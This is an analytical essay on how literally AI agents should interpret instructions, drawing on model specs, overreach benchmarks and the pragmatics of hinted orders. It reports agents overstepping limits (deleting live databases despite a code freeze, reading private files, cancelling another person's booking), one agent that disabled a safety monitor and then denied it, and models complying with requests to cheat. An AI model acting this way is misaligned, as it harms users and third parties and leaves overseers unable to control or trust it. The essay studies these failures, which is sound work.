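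People who want agents to keep close to the wording of instructions mostly value predictability. If an agent does only what users type, they can work out beforehand what it will do and check afterwards whether it did. This matters more for a model than for a human assistant, because a model that wrongly thinks "clean up" includes uninstalling software will repeat the mistake for thousands of users rather than in one office. An agent that acts on hints is also easier to trick, since an attacker only has to plant a hint in a file or on a web page.

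The case for going further is that instructions don't cover every situation. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it wrote that it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, it said that it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling the side effects. People delegate tasks partly to avoid thinking about those details.

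The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because filling a gap in a task differs from adding to it. An agent that sorts photographs into folders by year has to put the undated ones somewhere, even though the user never mentioned them, but it doesn't have to delete the blurred ones. Agency law makes a similar distinction when it lets an agent do whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. Some cases fall in between, such as removing exact duplicates while sorting. But an agent can also mention a step without taking it, in a note the user can read in a few seconds, and leave the decision to them.

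### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025

A year before the revision, OpenAI was already warning its models against both errors. The 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) told them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. In one example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A flat "no" would answer the question, but OpenAI prefers a reply that wouldn't spoil a child's belief, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. In another, a developer has set the model up as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The developer never forbade sports, but OpenAI wants the model to steer the user back to cooking because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

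Models were to "never overstep" by pursuing goals in ways that the instructions didn't directly state or logically dictate. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model could suggest what to say but was not allowed to message the colleague itself.

Taken literally, that limit would rule out most useful work, because hardly anything follows logically from an ordinary instruction. "Book me a trip to London", for example, doesn't specify a flight. OpenAI dealt with this by having the agent and user agree on what it called a scope of autonomy. This scope sets which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, none of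 which the user had mentioned, and asks whether these are right. Once the user agrees, these guesses become part of the instruction.

Agents were then always to keep to the agreed scope, even when leaving it seemed best for the user. OpenAI also warned against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they might get used to confirming everything. That worry seems reasonable, since Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests.

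In another of OpenAI's examples, similar to the one about the folder, a user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and "deleting old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the response OpenAI prefers, the assistant offers to show a list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving is sensible even though the user asked for deletion, because the request is unclear. Emails from the last six months aren't very old, so the user might have meant emails from before that. If the emails are archived, the user can recover any that the agent shouldn't have removed.

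### What the 2026 revision changed

The 29 October 2026 version explains the two dangers more fully, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions "only literally" fails to use its abilities where people most need them, in the cases they didn't fully anticipate. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own, and risks paternalism or worse.

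OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think for longer. It can raise these with the user, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Suppose a user dictates an angry email and says "Send it." A model that reads the instruction too narrowly sends the email without comment, while one that reads too much into it saves the email as a draft because it has concluded that the user will regret sending it. Under the new wording, the model can point out that the user may regret the email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

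Gabriel's list of possible targets for alignment included what a user would want if they were rational and informed. Under the 2026 wording, an agent can treat this as a reason to say something, but not as authorisation to act.

The older rule set out what models mustn't do, and the newer passage gives more of the reasons. It is less clear whether this will change what models do. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of the obvious examples, since few people would object to a quick warning. A harder case would be a user who has already said they don't want warnings.

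Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI has made its rule about side effects easier to override. In 2025 it was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. It is now a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly tell the model to relax it. He regrets the change, though he suggests it may make little practical difference given what users could already permit. The change does fit the rest of the revision, because a user who knowingly accepts a risk has made a decision that the model should respect. OpenAI also added a note that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly.

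These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they reliably behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. It admitted the same about the 2025 version in nearly the same words.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026) has a similar aim but relies less on rules. It compares two ways of guiding a model, clear rules and judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to argue around. But they can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgement adapts better but is less predictable. The constitution generally favours judgement and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would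 be severe, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

They also argue that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can affect its behavior more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. If that is right, training an agent to use a user's exact words as an excuse not to help could do more harm than a few unhelpful answers.

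The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it needn't fix them.

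The bug example is very close to OpenAI's treatment of the angry email. Both companies let the model interpret the user's aims broadly when deciding what to mention, but more narrowly when deciding what to do. They differ more in how they try to get that result. OpenAI's 2025 scope could be a written record with fields for the permitted tools and the maximum cost, which software could check. It would be much harder for an outsider to check whether Claude had read a request too liberally, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that judgement is harder to evaluate than rule-following.

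A written limit seems better than the agent's judgement for actions such as deleting files or spending money, because errors can be severe and the limit is easy to state. Judgement is more useful in writing and advice, where nobody could list in advance every change that an editor may make to an essay.

### When models became more literal

Developers have also had to adapt to changes in how much these models infer. In April 2025, OpenAI warned in its prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which had tended to guess more freely at a prompt's purpose. Prompts written for the older models could therefore stop working well, but adding one firm sentence stating the desired behaviour was nearly always enough to fix them.

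Anthropic gave similar advice for its Claude 4 models that year. Developers who wanted the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might now have to ask for it. The company warned that if a user asks "Can you suggest some changes?", the model may only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to make them. This is the same difficulty as with "Can you open the file?", except that here the model takes the words literally. Anthropic offered two sample prompts, one telling the model to make changes by default and the other telling it to make them only when the user clearly asks.

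This trend can be reconciled with OpenAI's later warning against following instructions only literally, because the two apply to different users. A developer who writes a two-page prompt and tests it on hundreds of cases wants the model to follow each line and add nothing. A person who types five words into a chat window leaves out nearly everything, so a model that serves both has to infer more of what that person wants. The length and care of a prompt are evidence of how much the writer left unsaid.

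### How often agents overreach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. In their opening example, a user called Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. Emily checks and finds that it removed nothing important. The agent would pass most safety tests because it did no harm, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure because Emily had asked only for suggestions.

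Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, started from 44 documented cases of agents overreaching, which the researchers expanded into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has three parts:

- the user's instruction
- the criteria for completing it
- a list of actions that count as outside the authorisation

In one task, the user wants an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but in the process it posts some of the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

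The researchers built the simulated environment so that agents could overreach but never had to. They ran four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 combinations. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

Completing a task didn't mean an agent had stayed within its authority. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included overreach, and completion and overreach were not correlated across the 24 combinations. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, finished about 95% of its tasks but had the three highest rates of completing a task while overreaching. More reasoning didn't help overall, as the overreach rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The harness made some difference. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two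 harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

Some agents overreached and still did not finish the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find this quarter's target figure in a workspace. It searched the user's home directory, outside the workspace, and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched pairs of tasks. In 87 pairs, one version contained a malicious instruction planted by an outsider, and the other contained some ordinary pressure, which might reach the agent through a saved memory, a file or a message from somebody else. The ordinary pressure led to more overreach with every model:

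| Model | Overreach with a malicious instruction | Overreach under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

One likely explanation is that developers have trained models to guard against planted commands, while an opportunity that looks helpful contains nothing suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest more generally that safety training may teach agents to avoid harm more than to respect limits. Their other comparison supports this only weakly, because the agents weren't especially good at avoiding harm either. In 91 pairs, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the extra action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

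### Whether asking prevents overreach

Agents in these tests could ask the user a question at any point, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing. They overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area.

Asking may not have caused the improvement. The adjustment didn't account for differences between individual tasks, and an agent may be more likely to ask when a task makes the limits obvious, in which case it might have behaved well anyway. Models that asked more also didn't always overreach less. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%, but Claude overreached more than Gemini under ordinary pressure.

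The simulated user was also unusually firm. It refused every overreaching action an agent proposed and never widened the agent's authority when answering a question. People in Yan's study of permission rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they were shown, so real users would probably block fewer of these actions. But an action the user has knowingly approved is no longer overreach, so asking would still serve part of its purpose. The rule for when to ask, which weighs the likelihood and harm of a mistake against the user's time, also applies here.

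### What the researchers had to decide for themselves

AuthorizationBench needs a fixed answer for what each user authorised, and the researchers supplied it. Emily's case is fairly clear, since "suggest" doesn't normally mean "do", but others are less clear. An agent that looks outside its workspace for a missing figure may be prying, or it may be acting as a resourceful assistant would. The students who labelled DelegationBench often disagreed about cases like this.

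Zhang and colleagues' checks don't fully settle this. A person reviewed 100 runs and agreed with the automated judge about overreach in 97% of them, but this mostly confirms that the judge can tell whether a listed action took place, not that the action belonged on the list. Two reviewers also examined 35 tasks and thought nearly all of them were well designed. This is better evidence, but it leaves 251 tasks unreviewed. The benchmark also misses any overreach that Zhang and colleagues didn't think to list.

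The researchers based their tasks on cases where agents had gone wrong and put a temptation in each one, so the 19.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents overreach in daily use. If one everyday task in fifty contained such a temptation, and agents otherwise stayed within bounds, the everyday rate would be about 0.4%, or one task in 260. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing agents and conditions than for estimating what a user should expect.

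### When the instruction leaves out the target

Emily's agent went beyond an instruction that was clear enough. Agents also have to cope with instructions that don't say what to act on. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old versions of code or rolling back a release. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying only the instruction:

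- Clarity of intent had four levels, from a fully stated action to one the agent had to infer.
- Certainty of target also had four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects.
- The stakes had two levels. The action affected either a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone.

This gave 2,208 prompts, which the researchers tried on five combinations of model and coding agent. Everything else stayed the same, including the tools and the correct action, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. A program then compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

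When the agents acted, they crossed at least one of these limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. They changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Configurations that acted more readily made more of both kinds of error, but a test that counted only successes would have favoured them because they also seemed to succeed more often.

These rates are far higher than AuthorizationBench's, largely because of the mix of prompts. Three-quarters of the prompts don't uniquely identify their target, and only one in 32 is fully explicit. If "the old one" fits three branches of code and the agent picks one at random, it will be wrong two times out of three. So the overall rate mostly measures how often agents guess when they should stop. The agents also ran with step-by-step confirmation switched off, which encouraged them to carry on. They could still end a run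 with a question, and Ji and colleagues recorded when they did.

More worryingly, raising the stakes barely reduced how often the agents acted. A careful person would tolerate some guessing on a test system and much less on one that customers depend on. In DelegationBench, by contrast, models that judged a proposed action were clearly more reluctant when it was irreversible. The two tests used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that an agent may recognise a risk when asked about it but not take it into account when acting. Kwon's probe study found a similar gap between what small models registered about a person's wishes and how they replied.

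The database deletion of April 2026 appears to have begun with an instruction of this kind. As Ji and colleagues describe, an agent at the company PocketOS was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The user meant the job to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent acted on the live system instead, and the deletion disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. An instruction limiting the agent to the staging system might have helped. Credentials that didn't work on the live system would have helped more, because they would have blocked the agent even if it ignored the instruction.

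### A gym's waiting list and a code freeze

Not all overreach comes from a missing detail. In one incident, a user asked an agent to move them up a gym's waiting list, and the agent cancelled another person's booking.

The agent understood what the user wanted but misread what the user was asking it to do to get it. Someone who makes this request to a receptionist expects them to check for cancellations or maybe speak to the manager. Hardly anybody would take it as a request to cancel another member's booking. The user hadn't ruled that out, but people rarely rule out things they don't expect anyone to do, just as diners who order a steak don't specify that it shouldn't be encased in concrete. Asking the user first would have been better than acting, but even the user's approval wouldn't have made the cancellation acceptable, because the booking belonged to someone else.

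In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his permission.

Deleting a database violates any plausible reading of a freeze, so this was disobedience. Ji and colleagues list Replit among the incidents that motivated their benchmark, and they name underspecified instructions as a core cause. That may be right for most of the incidents, but Lemkin could hardly have been more specific. A clearer instruction might have saved the stranger's place at the gym, but protecting Lemkin's database required either an agent that followed its instructions or a system that refused the command.

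An agent that misreads its instructions can look the same from the outside as one that knowingly breaks them, and the agent's own account may not show which happened. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The denial might suggest that the agent had recognized it was breaking a rule, but models also give false accounts of their actions for more ordinary reasons, such as losing track of what they did. The record of the instructions is usually better evidence. If they plainly prohibited the action, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

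### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started from users' complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*, whereas benchmarks start from researchers' ideas of what users want. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, such as going beyond the request, taking an important step without approval, or claiming to have done something it hadn't. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

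The researchers read posts until they had found 120 that described such failures, and drew up a first set of categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for categories they had missed, and added six. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier found 4,367 posts that fit at least one category.

That is about 2.7% of the posts, but this percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail. People post about unusual or infuriating experiences, some of the largest communities were about coding, and the classifier missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found. Mittal and colleagues use the posts only to identify kinds of failure.

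Researchers showed 73 experienced users descriptions of agent failures to learn how common each one was. One of the most common was an agent that kept running, using up time and computing power, without making progress. The failure that the fewest participants had encountered was exposing sensitive information, though researchers have studied it far more. So a list of the most alarming kinds of overreach may be a poor guide to what usually goes wrong.

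Participants in the study also thought that the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, and those who hadn't experienced a failure rated it as harder to notice than those who had. These are opinions about described scenarios, not measurements of what people overlook. But if these opinions are roughly right, users can't be relied on to catch an agent that reads too much into a request, which weakens the argument that they can always correct it afterwards. Watching every step isn't a solution either. One Reddit user, whose post the researchers paraphrase, supervised most of an agent's actions because it strayed so often, and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

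## Who answers for an order that was hinted but not stated

Most people who complain that an agent went too far didn't want what it did. But some people want a subordinate to do more than they say, and they choose their words so they can later deny having asked for it.

In 1170 Henry II was in a bitter dispute with Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. According to tradition, he asked in front of his knights, "Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?" Some of them then killed Becket in his cathedral. Henry denied that he had meant to incite a murder, and his defenders still say he was only expressing exasperation. His exact words are also uncertain. *Just saying, just kidding*, by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, gives a version that may be more accurate, in which Henry asks what drones and traitors he has brought up in his household, who let a low-born cleric treat their lord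 with such contempt. In that version he rebukes the knights for doing nothing but doesn't mention getting rid of anyone.

Whatever he said, Henry could have been in any of three states of mind:

- He was venting and wanted nothing done.
- He wanted Becket dead but didn't intend anyone to take the remark as a request.
- He intended the knights to recognise a request to kill Becket, and chose words he could disown.

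On Grice's account of meaning, Henry gave an order only in the last case. Knights who just wanted to please the king had little reason to care whether he had ordered the killing or merely hoped for it, but the difference matters to anyone judging Henry, because hoping for a crime isn't the same as asking for one. Even someone who is sure he gave an order may be unable to prove it. So assigning responsibility depends on what the speaker is committed to, meaning what others are entitled to hold them to, and on what anyone can prove.

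The same problem can arise with an AI agent. Suppose a manager writes to an agent that handles her company's email, "The auditors come on Monday. It would be a shame if they had to wade through all those old messages about the Leeds contract." The agent could summarize the messages for the auditors or delete them. If it deletes them, the manager can say she was only thinking of the auditors' time.

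### Insinuation

Camp describes the usual structure of an insinuation. The speaker communicates something risky by saying something harmless, and if anyone objects, the speaker was "just saying" the harmless thing. She cites a 1926 newspaper report about bank robbers in Detroit who picked up a cashier on the street and asked about his children. One robber's remark about the cashier's family was, taken literally, a kind one: "Wouldn't it be a pity if anything happened to break it up?"

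Philosophers sometimes picture a conversation as having a record of what each speaker has openly said and can be held to. A speaker who insinuates something communicates it while keeping it off that record. Witek points out that this combination is odd, because communication in Grice's sense requires an open intention, and a speaker who stays off the record is trying to keep theirs from being open.

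This kind of deniability requires more than the ability to cancel an implicature, which people often do when they have nothing to hide. Lee and Pinker (2010) observe in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* that it also requires a selfish motive, in which the speaker wants to withdraw the message from hostile listeners but leave it in place for friendly ones. The manager would want the agent, but not the auditors, to understand her.

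A denial doesn't always succeed, though. Camp thinks a speaker is liable for an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. On this view, liability depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words in that setting, so the speaker can't avoid it by citing a private intention. This is close to the reasonable-recipient standard, but it protects the speaker whenever an innocent reading is also reasonable.

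In politics, people can disagree about whether a hint was an order. In 2017 President Trump told James Comey, the FBI's director, that he hoped Comey could let go of a matter involving Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser. Comey testified that he took this as a directive and said it reminded him of Henry II's words about Thomas Becket. Senator James Risch and others replied that the president had only expressed a hope.

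By Camp's test, the manager's remark alone probably doesn't make her liable, since she might have wanted a summary. But if she had asked the agent ten minutes earlier whether anyone could recover deleted emails, it would be much harder to believe that the same remark was a request for a summary.

### Whether a hint commits the speaker

Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that only someone who states something explicitly takes full responsibility for its truth. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report that one reason people give for this view is that listeners have to infer what a speaker implies, so they are partly responsible for the result. By that reasoning, the knights share responsibility for the order because they inferred part of it.

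This argument seems weak when the hint works as planned. If Henry intended the knights to draw that conclusion, their reasoning was part of his plan. Two people can also both be fully responsible for one act, so the knights' guilt doesn't reduce the king's. Some indirect requests clearly commit the speaker. Someone who asks a colleague "Can you open the file?" can't credibly deny having wanted it opened. In *Sneaky Assertions*, García-Carpintero argues, against Fricker and others, that it is possible to assert things indirectly, and there seems to be no reason to treat orders differently.

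Hall and Mazzarella also mention a more moderate view, that implying something can commit a speaker as much as saying it, but that an audience can more easily keep track of what was said. This view fits Henry's case better. If he meant the knights to kill Becket, he was committed to it, and his wording only made that commitment harder to prove.

A related dispute is about whether misleading someone is better than lying to them. Suppose a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but misleading, and many people think it would be the better thing to say. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is equal. *Better lie* goes further and argues that misleading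 is usually worse, because it exploits more of the listener's trust. A misleader relies on the listener to accept what they assert, as a liar does, and also to work out what they seem to be implying.

According to Viebahn, Sam Berstler defends the usual view by arguing that liars treat other members of their linguistic community unfairly in a way that misleaders don't. Viebahn doubts this, partly because some lies don't involve that unfairness.

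Someone who hints at an order wants the recipient to understand it, so they needn't deceive the recipient. They deceive everyone else later, by saying "I never told anyone to do that." If the manager wanted the emails gone, this would be true but misleading, and on Saul's view no better than a lie. Similar reasoning suggests that hinting at a crime, though still hard to prove, is no better than ordering it, given the same intention and result. It may even be worse, because it leaves the subordinate to take the blame.

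### The bribery model

People use hints even though they are easy to misunderstand. The psychologist Steven Pinker and two colleagues at Harvard thought earlier theories couldn't fully explain why, because those theories treated conversation as purely cooperative. Their 2008 paper, *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee), models a speaker who doesn't know whether the listener is on their side.

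The police stop a driver for running a red light. The ticket is $100, a bribe would be $50, and an arrest for attempted bribery would cost $1,000. Half of the officers are corrupt, and the driver can't tell which. The driver can say nothing, offer the money openly, or hint, perhaps by wondering aloud whether they could take care of it here. A corrupt officer will take the hint, while an honest one may understand it just as well but can't prove it in court, so he writes the ticket.

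| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $1,000 | $525 |
| Hints | $50 | $100 | $75 |

So the hint is the cheapest option, but only because the two kinds of officer respond to it differently. Let *q* be the proportion of honest officers, *H* the chance that an honest officer makes an arrest after hearing the driver's words, and *C* the chance that a corrupt one takes the money. With these prices the expected cost is:

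*q* × [1,000*H* + 100(1 − *H*)] + (1 − *q*) × [50*C* + 100(1 − *C*)]

Both *H* and *C* rise as the driver speaks more directly. Suppose they were always equal, because every officer needed the same degree of certainty before acting. If an officer were equally likely to be honest or corrupt, the cost would be 100 + 425*H*, so any hint would be worse than silence. If fewer than about one officer in 19 were honest, an open offer would be cheapest. A hint would never beat both silence and an open offer, whatever the proportion of honest officers.

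Hinting at a bribe helps a driver only if honest officers need to be surer than corrupt ones that it is a bribe before they act. In Lee and Pinker's example, a corrupt officer acts when he is 80% certain and an honest one waits for 99%. That is plausible, since innocent drivers sometimes say similar things and a false arrest can get an officer into trouble. However, the advantage is easily lost. If corrupt officers always take the hint, its cost is 75 + 450*H*, where *H* is the share of hinting drivers whom honest officers arrest. Hinting is then worse than silence once *H* exceeds one in 18.

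### Hints that fool nobody

People also hint when the listener will obviously understand. Lee and Pinker asked 31 Harvard students to judge how certain an officer would be that various remarks were bribes. All but one said he would be 100% certain about an open offer. For a thinly veiled one, the most common answer was 99%. People seem to care about that remaining 1% of doubt, and Pinker and colleagues suggest that deniability only has to be possible, even if it isn't plausible.

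They explain this partly through common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. When the boy in the fairy tale shouts that the emperor is naked, the crowd can already see it, but now each person knows that the rest have seen it too, and they can laugh together. An open proposition creates the same common knowledge between two people, but after a hint, both can carry on as if nobody had asked for anything.

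People hint for reasons besides politeness. In another of Lee and Pinker's experiments, participants chose what a character would probably say in several situations. They picked a hint 58% of the time for a bribe and 86% for a threat. When a new employee needed help with a statistical analysis, they preferred a polite but direct request and never picked a hint more than 34% of the time, even when the favour was large and the employee was asking a supervisor.

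### A recipient that seldom refuses and keeps a log

A user who expects an AI agent to obey has little reason to hint at a request instead of stating it. A driver hints at a bribe because an honest officer might arrest him for offering one openly. An agent that objects to a request usually just declines it, and the user can try again or do the job themselves. The user also has less social awkwardness to avoid.

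But many agents keep a log that someone else may read later, so a user may have reason to hide a request from the log's reader instead of from the recipient. Suppose, using the driver's figures, that wrongdoing costs the user $50 if it goes well, that holding back costs $100, and that a proven order brings the $1,000 penalty. The agent always obeys, and there is a 10% chance that an investigator reads the log. An open order then has an expected cost of (0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 1,000) = $145, which is worse than holding back. A hint whose meaning the investigator can't prove costs only $50. If investigators could prove what a hint meant half the time, its expected cost would rise to $97.50, barely less than the cost of holding back.

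Logs make it harder to deny a hinted order than it was for Henry. Camp quotes a motto attributed to the Boston politician Martin Lomasney, which begins "Never write if you can speak" and ends with advice to wink rather than nod. A program that receives only text can't see a wink, so a complete log contains everything the agent had to go on. An investigator can therefore ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood the same input. Nobody can do this for Henry's knights, who saw his face and whose accounts of his words differ. The log still doesn't show what the user was thinking, and it is useless if the user has deleted it.

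People who read about a hint afterwards may also be too sure of what it meant. In a study by Lee and Pinker, participants thought that a woman's friend, told about a man's veiled sexual invitation, would be more certain of his intention than the woman who heard it. Lee and Pinker had expected the opposite. The participants were judging fictional characters, but an investigator reading a log is in much the same position as the friend.

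### Cheating on a die roll

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on whether people ask for more wrongdoing when they don't have to spell it out. The paper, published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported them for money, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so reporting every roll as a 6 earned the maximum of 60 cents.

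Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. They instructed the machine in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | about 95% |
| A machine followed rules stating what to report for each number | about 75% |
| A machine learned from one of three sets of examples (honest, partly dishonest or always 6) | about 50% |
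| A machine followed a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and those in the machine groups had to delegate. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and the pattern among them was almost the same as in the first experiment.

The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted everyone who didn't choose full accuracy as cheating to some degree. If people had turned it at random, about 14% would have looked honest, which is close to what the study found. But the choices weren't random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, reports that between a third and a half of people chose maximum profit. The results also held when the researchers compared the totals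 reported instead of sorting people into groups.

Participants who turned the dial openly stated a goal and left the means to the machine, which isn't hinting in Grice's sense. So the experiment is evidence about leaving the dishonest step unstated, as hints also do, but not about implied meaning. Turning a dial also takes less effort than writing six rules, and a setting labelled "maximize profit" may suggest that the experimenters approve of it. Vagueness can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when participants had to state the false numbers explicitly, a drop that Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

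### Asking in plain language

Later experiments are closer to how people use AI agents. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model, then stated what they had wanted each to report. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, which is roughly the rate for written rules and far below the rate for the dial. Participants asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the person.

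Before writing, participants watched short videos of the machine carrying out sample instructions, some of which only hinted at dishonest wishes, so they had seen that hints could work. If people cheated whenever they could deny it, there should have been more cheating here. Perhaps writing any sentence about the task, even a vague one, makes people think about what they are asking for.

Outside raters who read the same instructions thought that 40% asked for cheating. Köbis and colleagues suspect that some writers understated their dishonesty, but the raters may have seen requests that weren't there. Anyone judging a hinted order from a log would face the same uncertainty.

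Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, as did GPT-4. The people earned a bonus for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat lost them money. According to the Max Planck Institute, people complied with 42% of requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 93%. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants earned money and then declared it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Here participants did want slightly more cheating from machines than from people, intending a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a person 85.0%.

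Warnings helped mostly when they were blunt. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's message telling the model it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The three newer models still usually cheated when given general reminders about honesty. A developer can't write a separate prohibition for every possible misdeed, and a dishonest user wouldn't add one.

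These results show that the models of 2023 and 2024 were much more obedient than people, but show little about how models respond to hints. The main analysis sorts instructions by how much cheating the writer wanted, not by how openly they asked. One of the requests for full cheating was explicit and included the words "please cheat for the maximum". Current models may also refuse more often.

### Liability for what an agent inferred

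An agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes its principal wants, so a hint can confer authority just as an order can. An employee whose boss remarks that the visitors look hungry may reasonably buy sandwiches with company money. But a reasonable employee doesn't readily assume that the boss wants a crime, so it takes much stronger evidence to read the manager's remark about the auditors as permission to destroy emails. This standard protects people whose remarks were misunderstood, but it also protects those who hinted at a crime and meant it.

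Other legal rules don't require proof of an order. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes three from American law that might apply to AI agents. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within the scope of its job. A principal can also be liable for carelessly choosing an agent or for failing to supervise it. If courts applied these rules to AI, the manager's company might have to compensate someone harmed by the deletion even if she hadn't hinted at anything.

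The rule about choosing an agent also covers people who keep deniability without even hinting, by picking an agent because it cheats. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

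The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who was 80% sure that the manager wanted the emails deleted could find against her, while a criminal court should acquit her. Criminal courts have good reason to be cautious, since Derek Bentley was hanged after a trial in which the prosecution relied on a disputed reading of "Let him have it."

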